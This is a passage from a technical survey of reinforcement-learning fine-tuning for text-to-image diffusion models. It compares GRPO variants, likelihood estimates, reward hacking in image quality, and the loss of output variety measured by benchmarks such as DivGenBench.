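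GRPO's advantages cause a further problem, which would remain even with exact likelihoods. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Their mean is 0.7015 and their standard deviation is 0.00112, so the advantages are

$$\frac{-0.0015}{0.00112}\approx-1.34,\qquad -0.45,\qquad +0.45,\qquad +1.34.$$

If the scores were 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, the gaps would be a hundred times larger but the advantages would be the same. Training therefore weights four images with nearly equal scores as heavily as four with very different scores.

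Reward models often give similar images almost identical scores, so dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They show that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient's size is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation.

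Whether this leads to hacking depends on where the differences come from. Random errors favour different features each time, so they largely average out over many groups, though they make training noisier. A consistent bias does not average out. If the reward model gives slightly more saturated pictures an extra 0.001, and the images are otherwise equally good, every group pushes the model towards saturation at full strength. Wang and colleagues saw such drifts when they tuned FLUX with Flow-GRPO. Images became oversaturated when they trained on HPSv2 and unnaturally dark when they trained on UnifiedReward.

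The division also weakens any KL penalty, as in the earlier example of photographs and watercolours. Flow-GRPO's weight of $\beta=0.04$ acts like 0.000045 for the group with small gaps and 0.0045 for the group with large ones.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with pairwise comparisons. A second model, UnifiedReward-Think, picks the better image in every pair within a group. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread the rewards out between 0 and 1, which gives a larger standard deviation, and that relative judgments are more reliable than small differences in score.

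Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, so the larger standard deviation cannot explain any improvement. If the comparisons rank four images consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again ±1.34 and ±0.45, even if the images are almost identical. Comparisons discard the size of the gaps within a group, so a single outlier has less influence. Any other benefit has to come from more accurate judgments about which image is better.

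Pref-GRPO still scored highest in both evaluations. On UniGenBench, a 600-prompt benchmark that the same authors built, FLUX scored 61.3 before tuning, 58.8 after training on HPSv2 scores, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward scores and 69.5 after training with Pref-GRPO. The held-out ImageReward scores, in the same order, were 1.27, 1.34, 1.38 and 1.44.

These numbers are limited evidence about illusory advantage. The comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward, so a more capable judge may explain much of the gain. ImageReward also rose in the runs that produced oversaturated and dark images, so the evidence that Pref-GRPO avoided those faults comes from looking at the pictures. A more direct test would keep the same scores and remove only the division.

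This problem does not depend on denoising. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, GRPO was originally a method for language models, and the formula for its advantages contains only rewards. A language model trained on finely graded preference scores would therefore face the same problem. Rewards of 0 or 1 are less prone to it, because two answers either tie or differ by a full point. If all the answers in a group tie, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

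## Likelihood estimates compared on the same reward

GRPO-Guard and Pref-GRPO keep Flow-GRPO's trajectory-based estimate of the likelihood. Choi and colleagues, at ICML in 2026, measured the harm done by that estimate more directly by replacing it while keeping the same generator and reward. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different losses, likelihood estimates and samplers. As an alternative to adding up denoising steps, they used the ELBO, which needs only the finished image. Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT had already trained image models on finished images, and Reinforce Adjoint Matching followed a few months later.

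### A noisier target for the same answer

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, asked what DDPO's step probabilities train the network to predict. The log-probability of a step is largest when the predicted centre matches the next image $x_s$, which is only slightly cleaner than the current image $x_t$. Ordinary diffusion training uses the clean image $x_0$ as the target instead. Xue and colleagues prove that the two targets have the same average, so both lead to the same network in the long run, but the noisy target varies more. If both are written as estimates of $\nabla\log p_t$, the extra variance per coordinate is

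$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}.$$

This is zero at $s=0$ and grows as $s$ approaches $t$. Suppose every coordinate of the clean images follows a standard Gaussian. At $t=0.5$ the clean target has a variance of 2. A sampler with steps of 0.1 adds 3.2 to that variance, and one with steps of 0.025 adds 18. The finer sampler also takes more steps, each with independent noise, so part of the increase averages out over a whole path.

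Xue and colleagues tested the effect in ordinary pretraining, without a reward, on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64. Models trained with noisy targets still improved, but their FID was consistently worse under the same settings. The proof also ignores the error from finite steps and assumes that the images on a sampling path are distributed like noised copies of the finished image. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption, just as it can break the equivalence of Flow-GRPO's two samplers. By this argument, DDPO and its descendants should learn slowly, but they should hack the reward more only if the extra noise also moves the model in directions that the reward does not measure.

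### Three methods that train on finished images

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) removes the noisy target. It generates an image, scores it, adds noise to it and computes the usual denoising error. With $u=\epsilon-x_0$ for the correct velocity, it minimises

$$A\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-u\rVert^2.$$

AWM trains the network to denoise an image better if its advantage is positive and worse if it is negative. Any sampler can supply the images. On GenEval, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 in about one sixteenth of the GPU time and later reached 0.985. On text rendering, it reached 0.96 in 58 GPU hours, whereas Flow-GRPO took 416 to reach 0.89.

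When the advantage is negative, this loss has no minimum. If the old network predicts a velocity of 0 and a bad image has a correct velocity of 1, the loss keeps falling as the prediction moves to −1, −10 and beyond. Something else, such as a penalty or the good images in the batch, has to keep the prediction from moving further away.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, give bad images a finite target. They convert each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, treated as the probability that the image is good. With their strength parameter at 1, the loss is

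$$r\,\lVert v_\theta-u\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert(2v_{\mathrm{old}}-v_\theta)-u\rVert^2.$$

The second term uses the prediction reflected about the old one. In the example, a completely bad image ($r=0$) moves the prediction to −1 and no further, and an average image ($r=0.5$) leaves it at 0.

Zheng and colleagues call the method likelihood-free and argue that it avoids the bias of earlier approximations. Its derivation uses no likelihood, but at the first update, when $v_\theta$ still equals $v_{\mathrm{old}}$, the gradient of its loss is $2(2r-1)(v_{\mathrm{old}}-u)$, which is AWM's gradient with an advantage of $2r-1$. Both methods lower the denoising error of good images and raise that of bad ones, so both share the weakness that the ELBO can fall without the likelihood falling.

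DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations. Without the terms for bad images, rewards collapsed almost at once, although in language models training on good answers alone is a strong baseline. Training was also unstable when the latest model always generated the images, so Zheng and colleagues generated them with a slowly updated copy.

Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, arrived at a similar loss from the theory behind *Adjoint Matching*. Because the ideal tuned model reweights finished images without changing the noising process, training can sample an image with an ODE sampler and add noise to it as in pretraining. Their method, RAM, moves the prediction towards

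$$v_{\mathrm{ref}}+A\,(u-v_\theta),$$

treating this target as fixed during each update. The resulting gradient is $2(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}})+2A(v_\theta-u)$. Its second part is AWM's gradient, and the first part comes from a velocity penalty that pulls the model towards the original with equal weight at all times. RAM therefore needs no separate KL term.

To limit the noise, Bergmeister and colleagues leave out a term that penalizes future changes to the path. The solution therefore only approximates the ideal distribution, with an error that vanishes for small rewards. RAM reached 0.97 on GenEval after 270 training steps and matched Flow-GRPO's best scores in 34 to 50 times fewer steps.

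### A ratio made from two denoising errors

When training reuses a batch of images, it needs an importance ratio. ELBO-based methods compute it from the errors that the old and new networks make on the same image, with the same noise and time:

$$\hat\rho=\exp\big(e_{\mathrm{old}}-e_\theta\big),\qquad e=w(t)\,\lVert v-u\rVert^2.$$

If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the ratio is $e^{0.05}$, or 1.05, and the image counts as 5% more likely. Sharing the noise matters because the error varies from one noise draw to another, often by more than a single update changes it.

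As McAllister and colleagues showed for their version, this ratio mixes the change in likelihood with the change in the gap between the bound and the likelihood. Suppose an update tightens the bound on a good image by 0.3 nats without changing the image's likelihood. The ratio is then $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, so PPO with its usual upper limit of 1.2 would stop reinforcing the image even though it is no more likely than before.

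Taking the exponential adds further error when the estimate uses few draws. If the log-ratio is 0.4 for one draw and −0.4 for another, its average is zero and the ratio should be 1, but averaging the two computed ratios gives 1.08.

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how a program scales the error. AWM's published pseudocode averages the squared error over coordinates instead of summing it. For a compressed picture of 65,536 numbers, a change of 0.3 nats in the bound shifts the average by about 0.000005, so the ratio stays at almost exactly 1. Averaging therefore hides real changes in likelihood as much as false ones of the same size.

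AWM also makes only one update per batch in its main experiments, so the ratio starts and ends at 1. The gap still affects training. According to *GenPO++*, the gradient of an ELBO-based objective is

$$A\,\hat\rho\,\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(x_0)-\nabla D_\theta(x_0)\big),$$

where $D$ is the gap. Setting the ratio to 1 removes the clipping error and leaves the second term in place.

### One reward, two estimates

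Choi and colleagues compared four losses, which performed about equally well. The simplest loss, the exact policy gradient (EPG), uses the likelihood ratio without clipping it and does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. PEPG adds a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the batch, and PAR fits the log-ratio to the advantage by regression. With the ELBO and an ODE sampler, these three losses all reached 0.96 on GenEval, while GRPO, which clips the ratio and divides the advantages, reached 0.94.

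The next table shows how EPG's results changed with a different likelihood estimate. All tuned models were trained on GenEval alone. "Guidance" refers to classifier-free guidance, used during training for the tuned models and during sampling for the original model.

| Estimate | Sampler | Guidance | GenEval | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | no | 0.24 | 5.13 | 20.51 | 0.204 | −0.58 |
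| Original model | – | yes | 0.63 | 5.36 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| Trajectory | SDE | no | 0.92 | 4.55 | 21.39 | 0.240 | 0.83 |
| Trajectory | SDE | yes | 0.95 | 5.12 | 22.48 | 0.263 | 1.15 |
| ELBO | SDE | no | 0.90 | 5.03 | 22.00 | 0.252 | 0.75 |
| ELBO | ODE | no | 0.96 | 5.33 | 22.77 | 0.281 | 1.19 |

Among the tuned models, the one trained with the ELBO and an ODE sampler did best on every score shown. Its aesthetic score was 5.33, compared with 4.55 for the trajectory-based model without guidance. It also reached a higher reward, so its better picture quality did not come from stopping training earlier. The trajectory-based model scored well below both versions of the original model on aesthetics.

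But these two runs differ in the sampler as well as the estimate. Choi and colleagues could not have tested the trajectory estimate with an ODE sampler, because the estimate does not exist for that sampler. The run with the ELBO and an SDE sampler comes closest to changing only the estimate. In that run, the aesthetic score rose by 0.48, while GenEval fell by 0.02 and ImageReward by 0.08.

That run may understate how well the ELBO can perform. It was the only configuration that needed a limit on gradient size to remain stable. With PEPG instead of EPG, the ELBO and an SDE sampler reached 0.96 on GenEval, 5.47 on aesthetics and 1.35 on ImageReward, better than either trajectory-based run. No trajectory-based run used PEPG, though, so the different loss could account for some of the improvement.

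Adding guidance to trajectory-based training also had a large effect, raising the aesthetic score by 0.57 and ImageReward by 0.32. These gains equal about three quarters of the aesthetic gap and nearly all of the ImageReward gap between the trajectory estimate without guidance and the ELBO with an ODE sampler. Someone who compared only the two runs without guidance would attribute both gaps entirely to the likelihood estimate and the sampler.

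Choi and colleagues call the ELBO the dominant factor behind efficient training, and their timings support this indirectly. The ELBO with an SDE sampler reached 0.95 only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO, but with an ODE sampler it was 4.68 times faster. The two ELBO runs needed similar numbers of prompts, but the SDE sampler took 40 steps per image and the ODE sampler took 10, which explains nearly all of the difference. The ELBO therefore sped up training mainly by making the faster sampler usable.

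Over three repeated runs, PEPG with the ELBO and an ODE sampler took 90 GPU hours on average to reach 0.95. Trajectory-based EPG took 750 hours and ended at 0.93. Flow-GRPO, which also uses the trajectory estimate, took 423 hours, so the trajectory estimate alone does not explain why EPG was so slow.

### The weighting closest to the likelihood was the unstable one

A denoising error equals the negative ELBO, up to a constant, only when the weight $w(t)$ is $(1-t)/t$. Choi and colleagues call this path-KL weighting and compare it with two alternatives. Simple weighting sets $w(t)=1$. Adaptive weighting multiplies the squared error by $t$ and divides it by the error's average size, which keeps the loss on a similar scale throughout training.

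Only the two path-KL versions were unstable. One estimated the error at a single time, and the other combined all the times on the sampler's schedule. Simple and adaptive weighting worked well with both kinds of estimate. Since averaging over more times did not make path-KL stable, noise in the estimate was probably not the only problem.

Both earlier papers report similar results. Xue and colleagues found that weights of 1 or $t$ worked better than $(1-t)/t$. Zheng and colleagues found that training collapsed with a weight of $1-t$, which also favours nearly clean images, and was more stable when noisier images had more weight.

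Like the path KL, this weighting mostly emphasizes nearly finished images, where the network mainly separates faint noise from fine detail. A reward for the right number of objects depends mostly on much earlier denoising steps. This mismatch may explain the instability, although none of the three papers isolates the cause.

The result complicates the paper's conclusion that a high-quality likelihood estimator is the key to success. Of the three weightings, path-KL is the best justified as a likelihood estimate, but it performed worst. Simple and adaptive weighting do not guarantee a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood, but they train the network more reliably. Xue and colleagues make the related point that visual quality and likelihood differ in diffusion models. A stable training signal from clean images seems to have helped more in these experiments than an accurate probability.

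### How strong is the evidence for "without reward hacking"?

The abstract states that the method improves GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95 "without reward hacking". The 0.24 is the original model's score without guidance, a setting few people would use. With guidance, the original model scores 0.63. That is the matching starting point, because the appendix states that Choi and colleagues used guidance when they evaluated all models on GenEval and text rendering, including models trained without it.

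The same choice matters for the held-out scores. ImageReward rose from −0.58 to 1.19, but guidance alone raises it to 0.85. Zheng and colleagues describe guidance as a kind of training-free reinforcement, with the prompted prediction as the good example and the unprompted prediction as the bad one. A model tuned without guidance can therefore gain a lot by learning to imitate it, and these gains could hide a loss caused by hacking.

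The ELBO model still seems to compare well with the guided original. It gained 0.34 on ImageReward and 0.43 on PickScore, and its aesthetic and HPSv2.1 scores barely changed. But Choi and colleagues list GenEval as the evaluation prompt set for the tuned models, whereas the original's held-out scores come from DrawBench. Their Flow-GRPO scores are also identical to those that Zheng and colleagues published for DrawBench. Small differences between the ELBO model and either the original or Flow-GRPO are therefore hard to interpret.

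Chance also affected the scores. In the main results, PEPG and PAR with an ODE sampler scored 0.289 and 0.300 on HPSv2.1, but over three runs each they averaged 0.269 and 0.263, slightly below the guided original's 0.279. Both had an average aesthetic score of 5.35, almost the same as the original's.

For text rendering, Choi and colleagues trained on text accuracy, PickScore, CLIP score and HPSv2.1 with equal weight, so only the aesthetic score and ImageReward were held out. Both were good, at 5.33 and 1.34 respectively.

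AWM did much worse in Choi and colleagues' rerun on the same task, with a text accuracy of 0.80, an aesthetic score of 4.53 and an ImageReward of −0.13. The aesthetic score was even lower than the 5.13 of the original model without guidance. AWM uses the simply weighted denoising error, so this kind of estimate does not by itself protect picture quality. In the appendix, they mention the combined reward for their own method and for DiffusionNFT but not for AWM. If they trained AWM on text accuracy alone, that could explain much of its poor result.

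All of these checks are learned scorers that rate one image at a time, so none can detect a loss of variety. Most build on CLIP and may share its weaknesses. Choi and colleagues list diversity metrics among the evaluations still to be done. "Without reward hacking" therefore means that several scorers showed no clear loss of quality, and mode collapse remains possible.

Two further tests do support the method. It scored 0.93 on GenEval for object classes absent from training, compared with 0.90 for Flow-GRPO and 0.64 for the original model, so its improvement was not limited to the objects used in training. On the larger generator FLUX, it raised GenEval from 0.66 to 0.93 and ImageReward from 0.96 to 1.18, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.71 to 5.60.

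### Similar estimates, very different damage

Bergmeister and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that ELBO-based methods can hack a reward. They retrained AWM and DiffusionNFT with text accuracy as the reward and compared them with RAM and with Flow-GRPO's published results. They trained each model until the reward levelled off or started to fall. The held-out scores come from DrawBench.

| Model | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
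|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.56 | 5.41 | 4.08 | 0.82 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| AWM | 0.97 | 5.01 | 2.83 | −0.85 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 4.87 | 3.01 | −0.97 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 5.23 | 3.90 | 0.44 |

Flow-GRPO, the trajectory-based method, kept its image quality here, while all three methods that train on finished images lost some. But Flow-GRPO also stopped at a lower reward, so the comparison does not show that it would have kept its quality at a reward of 0.97. Bergmeister and colleagues note that RAM also has better image quality if training stops earlier.

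AWM and RAM reached the same reward, but their ImageReward scores differ by 1.29. Part of the difference comes from guidance. Bergmeister and colleagues used it to evaluate RAM but not the retrained AWM and DiffusionNFT, because it lowered the text accuracy of those two methods. However, AWM and DiffusionNFT scored below −0.58, the original model's score without guidance, so the lack of guidance cannot fully explain their low scores.

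The likelihood estimate probably doesn't explain the rest, since AWM and RAM have almost the same reward gradient. Their penalties differ more, because RAM's always pulls the model towards the original. In its published settings, AWM penalizes drift from a moving average of the model in training, which limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can go. DiffusionNFT's published algorithm doesn't refer to the original model after the start of training. If the retrained versions kept these settings, AWM and DiffusionNFT, the two methods that broke down, were also the two without a fixed model as an anchor. Bergmeister and colleagues likewise attribute RAM's resistance to hacking to its anchor.

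The reward matters as well. Choi and colleagues trained DiffusionNFT on text accuracy plus three preference and caption scores, and its ImageReward was 0.97 instead of −0.97. Differences in prompts and guidance contribute to this gap. When both groups used GenEval as the only reward, DiffusionNFT's ImageReward was 1.21 in one paper and 0.30 in the other. The gap for text rendering is about twice as large, which suggests that the added rewards prevented much of the harm.

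AWM's GenEval results vary even more between groups. Xue and colleagues report 0.985, Choi and colleagues 0.89, and Bergmeister and colleagues 0.83. The last group attributes its lower figure to using 48 prompts per step instead of 72. Because results for a single method vary this much, a difference of a few hundredths between two methods is weak evidence about their likelihood estimates.

### Less noise, but no more variety

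Trajectory-based training can also become much more efficient without the ELBO. Lee and colleagues find that policy gradients based on denoising steps are unbiased but get noisier as the image becomes clean. Their redesign uses more computation on the steps where it improves the estimate most and makes the update limits comparable across steps. It reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO. The trajectory estimate therefore doesn't lower the highest reward that training can reach, at least on GenEval.

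McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, dispensed with step probabilities in the gradient. David McAllister had also led the work on the ELBO-based ratio. The new method, FDFO, generates two images from the same starting noise and adds slightly different noise along the way. If the images are $x$ and $\hat x$, the product

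$$\big(r(\hat x)-r(x)\big)\,(\hat x-x)$$

always points from the worse image to the better one. FDFO trains the velocity at every step of both paths in this direction. In Flow-GRPO, by contrast, each step learns from its own random noise, and nearly half of these individual updates may lower the reward.

One experiment compared FDFO with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without a KL penalty or guidance, so that neither could mask the difference. The main reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgment of whether the image matched the prompt. At similar rewards, Flow-GRPO's images had drifted further in style than FDFO's. In long runs, they also developed a grid-like pattern, which came and went during training and never appeared with FDFO.

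They attribute both faults to noisy updates, which push the model in random directions wherever the reward has little influence. The comparison at similar reward supports the earlier suggestion that variance can worsen hacking even when the gradient is unbiased. But the evidence is visual, and the images of the worst grid patterns are handpicked.

An ablation again shows that results depend heavily on the sampler. It used OneIG-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well images match their prompts and was not used in training. After 200 epochs, Flow-GRPO scored 71.1. With FDFO's sampler, which adds noise differently, it scored 76.7, and with FDFO's updates as well it scored 82.1. The best scores at any point in training were 79.6, 82.9 and 83.1, respectively. FDFO's updates made training much faster, but the change of sampler produced most of the improvement in the best score.

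FDFO and the method it was compared with lost variety about equally fast for a given gain in reward, and guidance reduced variety further in both. Passaro and colleagues also found that RAM gained reward at the expense of variety. The choice of reward made a clearer difference in the FDFO experiments, where variety declined fastest when the models trained on PickScore and slowest when they trained on the vision-language model's answers.

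## DivGenBench and the loss of variety in tuned image models

Most held-out scores rate one picture at a time, so a model that draws the same excellent portrait for every seed can do well on all of them. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) calls this failure preference mode collapse and introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to biases in reward models, while other researchers attribute it to the tuning objective, and neither explanation depends on a poor likelihood estimate.

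### How to measure variety

The most common measure of variety compares images generated from the same prompt. A network such as DreamSim turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average distance between all pairs of vectors. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues generate 40 images for each of 40 prompts and average the squared distances within each prompt.

Broken images can inflate this average. Suppose seven of eight images are identical and the eighth is garbled, at a distance of 0.8 from the others. The garbled image appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so the average distance is 0.20. A model that produces four identical good daytime scenes and four identical good night scenes, with a distance of 0.3 between the two kinds, scores 0.17. Liu, Li and colleagues reward variety during training but cap the bonus because noisy or low-quality images can receive too much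 of it.

The choice of encoder also affects whether a measure detects lost variety. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the variance of a flow model's images during tuning. It stayed nearly constant in the compressed space where the generator works but fell in the reward model's feature space. A slightly different eye size changes the compressed image but barely changes its content, so a low-level measure can miss the collapse entirely.

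Other measures estimate how wide a range the images cover. Recall compares that range with the original model's. The Vendi score of $n$ images ranges from 1, if they are all identical, to $n$, if they have nothing in common. The score can change with the number of images, so only scores for sets of equal size are comparable.

These measures can disagree. CADS, a sampling method that adds noise to the prompt's representation, raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's DreamSim distance from 0.748 to 0.781 and its Vendi score from 79 to 83, but recall was only 0.66 and PickScore fell. Some of the extra variety therefore probably lay outside the original model's range. The original model's recall was exactly 1, apparently because Liu, Li and colleagues compared its images with themselves, so a fresh sample might also have scored below 1.

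### Four kinds of breadth

DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions, and every prompt states the attribute it asks for.

- **Identity.** The prompts describe portraits by age, ethnicity, gender and a physical feature. The score is the average similarity between faces according to a face-recognition network, so lower is better.
- **Style.** The prompts name one of 27 art styles. The score estimates how many paintings in the WikiArt collection are the closest match to some generated image, relative to the same estimate for a set of real paintings.
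- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. The score is one minus the average overlap between the objects' positions in different images for the same prompt.
- **Tone.** The prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of these three quantities across images.

Only the layout score compares images generated from the same prompt. The other three test whether a model still responds to different instructions, but none of the formulas checks whether an image matches its prompt. A model that swapped Cubist and Baroque, generating each when asked for the other, could keep its style score.

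The layout score can even count mistakes as variety, because it divides the total overlap by the larger number of objects. If one image shows three boats and another shows the same three boats in the same places plus two more, their layouts are scored as 40% different.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX on HPSv2.1 with DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO, the gradient-based method SRPO and their own method, D²-Align.

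| Model | HPSv2.1 (trained) | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

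Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of FLUX's style coverage and more than half of its tonal variety. Its held-out ImageReward score did not reflect this loss and rose slightly, from 1.67 to 1.70, but its GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.52. When 20 evaluators chose which of the five models best showed the requested range of tones, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the original FLUX 26.7%.

The comparison between tuning methods is less even. Chen and colleagues trained the two GRPO methods for 300 steps, but trained SRPO and D²-Align's generator for only 20. SRPO ended with a lower score than the original model on the reward it was trained to raise, so its good variety scores are weak evidence of how well it resists collapse.

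Another set of runs, which used the CLIP score as a second reward, allows a fairer comparison. In these runs, Flow-GRPO reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.343, the same as D²-Align in the table, with a style coverage of 0.133 and a tonal variety of 0.316. D²-Align had nearly twice the style coverage at that score, although the two runs differed in both reward and algorithm.

### Changing the direction of the reward

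D²-Align starts from an observation about HPSv2.1, which overrates smooth, glossy pictures. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such a picture. Chen and colleagues replace hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$ in the space of prompt embeddings. If $e$ is the prompt's embedding, the corrected reward compares the image with

$$\tilde e=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-),$$

where $e_+$ and $e_-$ are $e+b$ and $e-b$, rescaled to unit length. For a small $b$, and ignoring the rescaling, this is $e+2b$. The correction thus shifts every prompt in the same direction.

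The first 3,000 training steps update only $b$ to maximise the corrected score of images that FLUX already produces. Then $b$ stays fixed and the generator trains on the corrected reward.

The first-stage loss has no term for variety or glossiness. One possible explanation is that $b$ comes to point towards the typical features of FLUX's own images. The corrected reward would then favour images like the original model's, which would partly keep the tuned model close to the original. Chen and colleagues interpret $b$ as a correction of the reward model's bias and do not test this alternative.

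Their most informative experiment trained DanceGRPO on the corrected reward and kept its other settings the same. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tonal variety from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the original FLUX. GenEval recovered from 0.52 to 0.64. However, HPSv2.1, the uncorrected reward, fell from 0.361 to 0.319, leaving less than a fifth of the model's gain. A smaller change to the model could explain part of the recovery, but it would not explain why variety exceeded the original model's. Both runs estimated likelihoods the same way, so the severity of the collapse depended heavily on the reward.

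### An optimum that is already narrow

An unbiased reward would not necessarily prevent the collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that common settings give the objective itself a narrow optimum. Let $G_\beta\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ be the ideal tuned model and $Z$ its normalising constant. The objective then becomes

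$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert p_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert G_\beta).$$

Since $\beta\log Z$ is a constant, maximising the objective means matching $G_\beta$, whichever algorithm does the work. The objective is also strictly concave, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out, so it has no second optimum with more variety. For any two outputs $x$ and $y$, the constant cancels:

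$$\log\frac{G_\beta(x)}{G_\beta(y)}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}.$$

If the original model produces two outputs equally often, as in the earlier example of photographs and watercolours, the odds in favour of the one with the higher reward grow exponentially with $1/\beta$ for a fixed difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues write that at $\beta=0.001$ there is effectively only one solution left.

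If two outputs have the same reward, perfect tuning does not change their relative odds, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose the original model draws cars from the side 99 times out of 100 and from the front once, and both views score equally well. Perfect tuning would keep that 99 to 1 ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because the optimum does not cover all good outputs evenly, but an unchanged ratio does not explain why a tuned model has less variety than the original.

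The proof depends on the settings, because the optimum stays broad when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward. The version published at ICLR in 2026 therefore limits its claim to common settings such as weak regularisation and equal rewards.

Reversing the penalty's direction does not guarantee variety either. With a forward KL, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p^*(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\lambda-r(x)},$$

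where the constant $\lambda$ lies above the highest reward. As $\beta$ shrinks, lower-scoring outputs become rarer roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially. In the two-style example at $\beta=0.02$, watercolours would keep 9% of the output instead of under 1%. The forward KL thus slows the collapse considerably, but the optimum still narrows to the highest-scoring outputs in the end.

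### When a style stops appearing

Training can also make a model narrower than this optimum. As Liu, Li and colleagues noted in proposing their method, DRIFT, the KL penalty pushes back only on images that the current model still produces. Consider two styles with equal rewards that the original model draws equally often. If one now has a share $w$ of the output, the penalty pushes its log-odds back up with a strength of

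$$\beta\,w(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.022 when the share is 20%, 0.0045 at 1% and 0.00009 at 0.01%. The push fades as the share shrinks, even with unlimited samples. Small batches make this worse because, at a share of 1%, about 79% of groups of 24 images contain no example of the style. This applies to any model that trains on its own outputs, including a language model with exact likelihoods.

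The other half of DRIFT's argument does depend on having many denoising steps. Tuning leads the model to noisy images that the original model rarely encountered, where the original is a poor guide, and the discrepancies build up from step to step. For example, if each of ten steps removes 10% of the paths still heading towards a style, only about 35% remain.

But a path KL adds up the drift over the same steps, so it also penalises the accumulated change. Language models also generate in many steps, so errors could accumulate there too. A weakness specific to diffusion models would have to be the original network's unreliable predictions on unfamiliar noisy images, which Liu, Li and colleagues do not measure separately.

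DRIFT changes training in three ways. For each prompt, it generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group of similar ones to leave out outliers. It adds noise to the prompt embeddings. It also gives each image a capped bonus for its DreamSim distance from the others in its group.

Liu, Li and colleagues' theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged cannot hold as stated. By their own derivation, the bonuses along a path add up to the variety of the finished image. Training therefore maximises the score plus a variety bonus, so it can favour an image with a slightly lower score if that image adds more variety. This change to the objective is a plausible reason the bonus helps.

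### A stronger penalty on the early steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the collapse as competition between kinds of image. If $w_k$ is the share of kind $k$ and $\bar r_k$ its average reward, then in an idealised model of training without a penalty

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_k(t)\propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}.$$

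Eventually only the kind with the highest reward remains. The solution has the same form as the ideal optimum with $\beta=1/t$. In this idealised case, training without a penalty passes through the same distributions as a KL penalty with a shrinking weight, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty.

Liu, Huang and colleagues based their remedy on when variety arises. They made images share their first few denoising steps and measured how similar the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety, which is consistent with Annealed Importance Guidance using the original model early in sampling. The usual KL penalty divides each step's squared change by the noise variance, so it is weakest at these noisy early steps.

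DiverseGRPO removes this division for the first four steps and drops the penalty for the rest. It also groups the images for a prompt by DreamSim distance and gives each image a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n_k$ is the size of the image's group. With 24 images, this factor is 3.46 for an image in a group of two and 1.04 for one in a group of 22.

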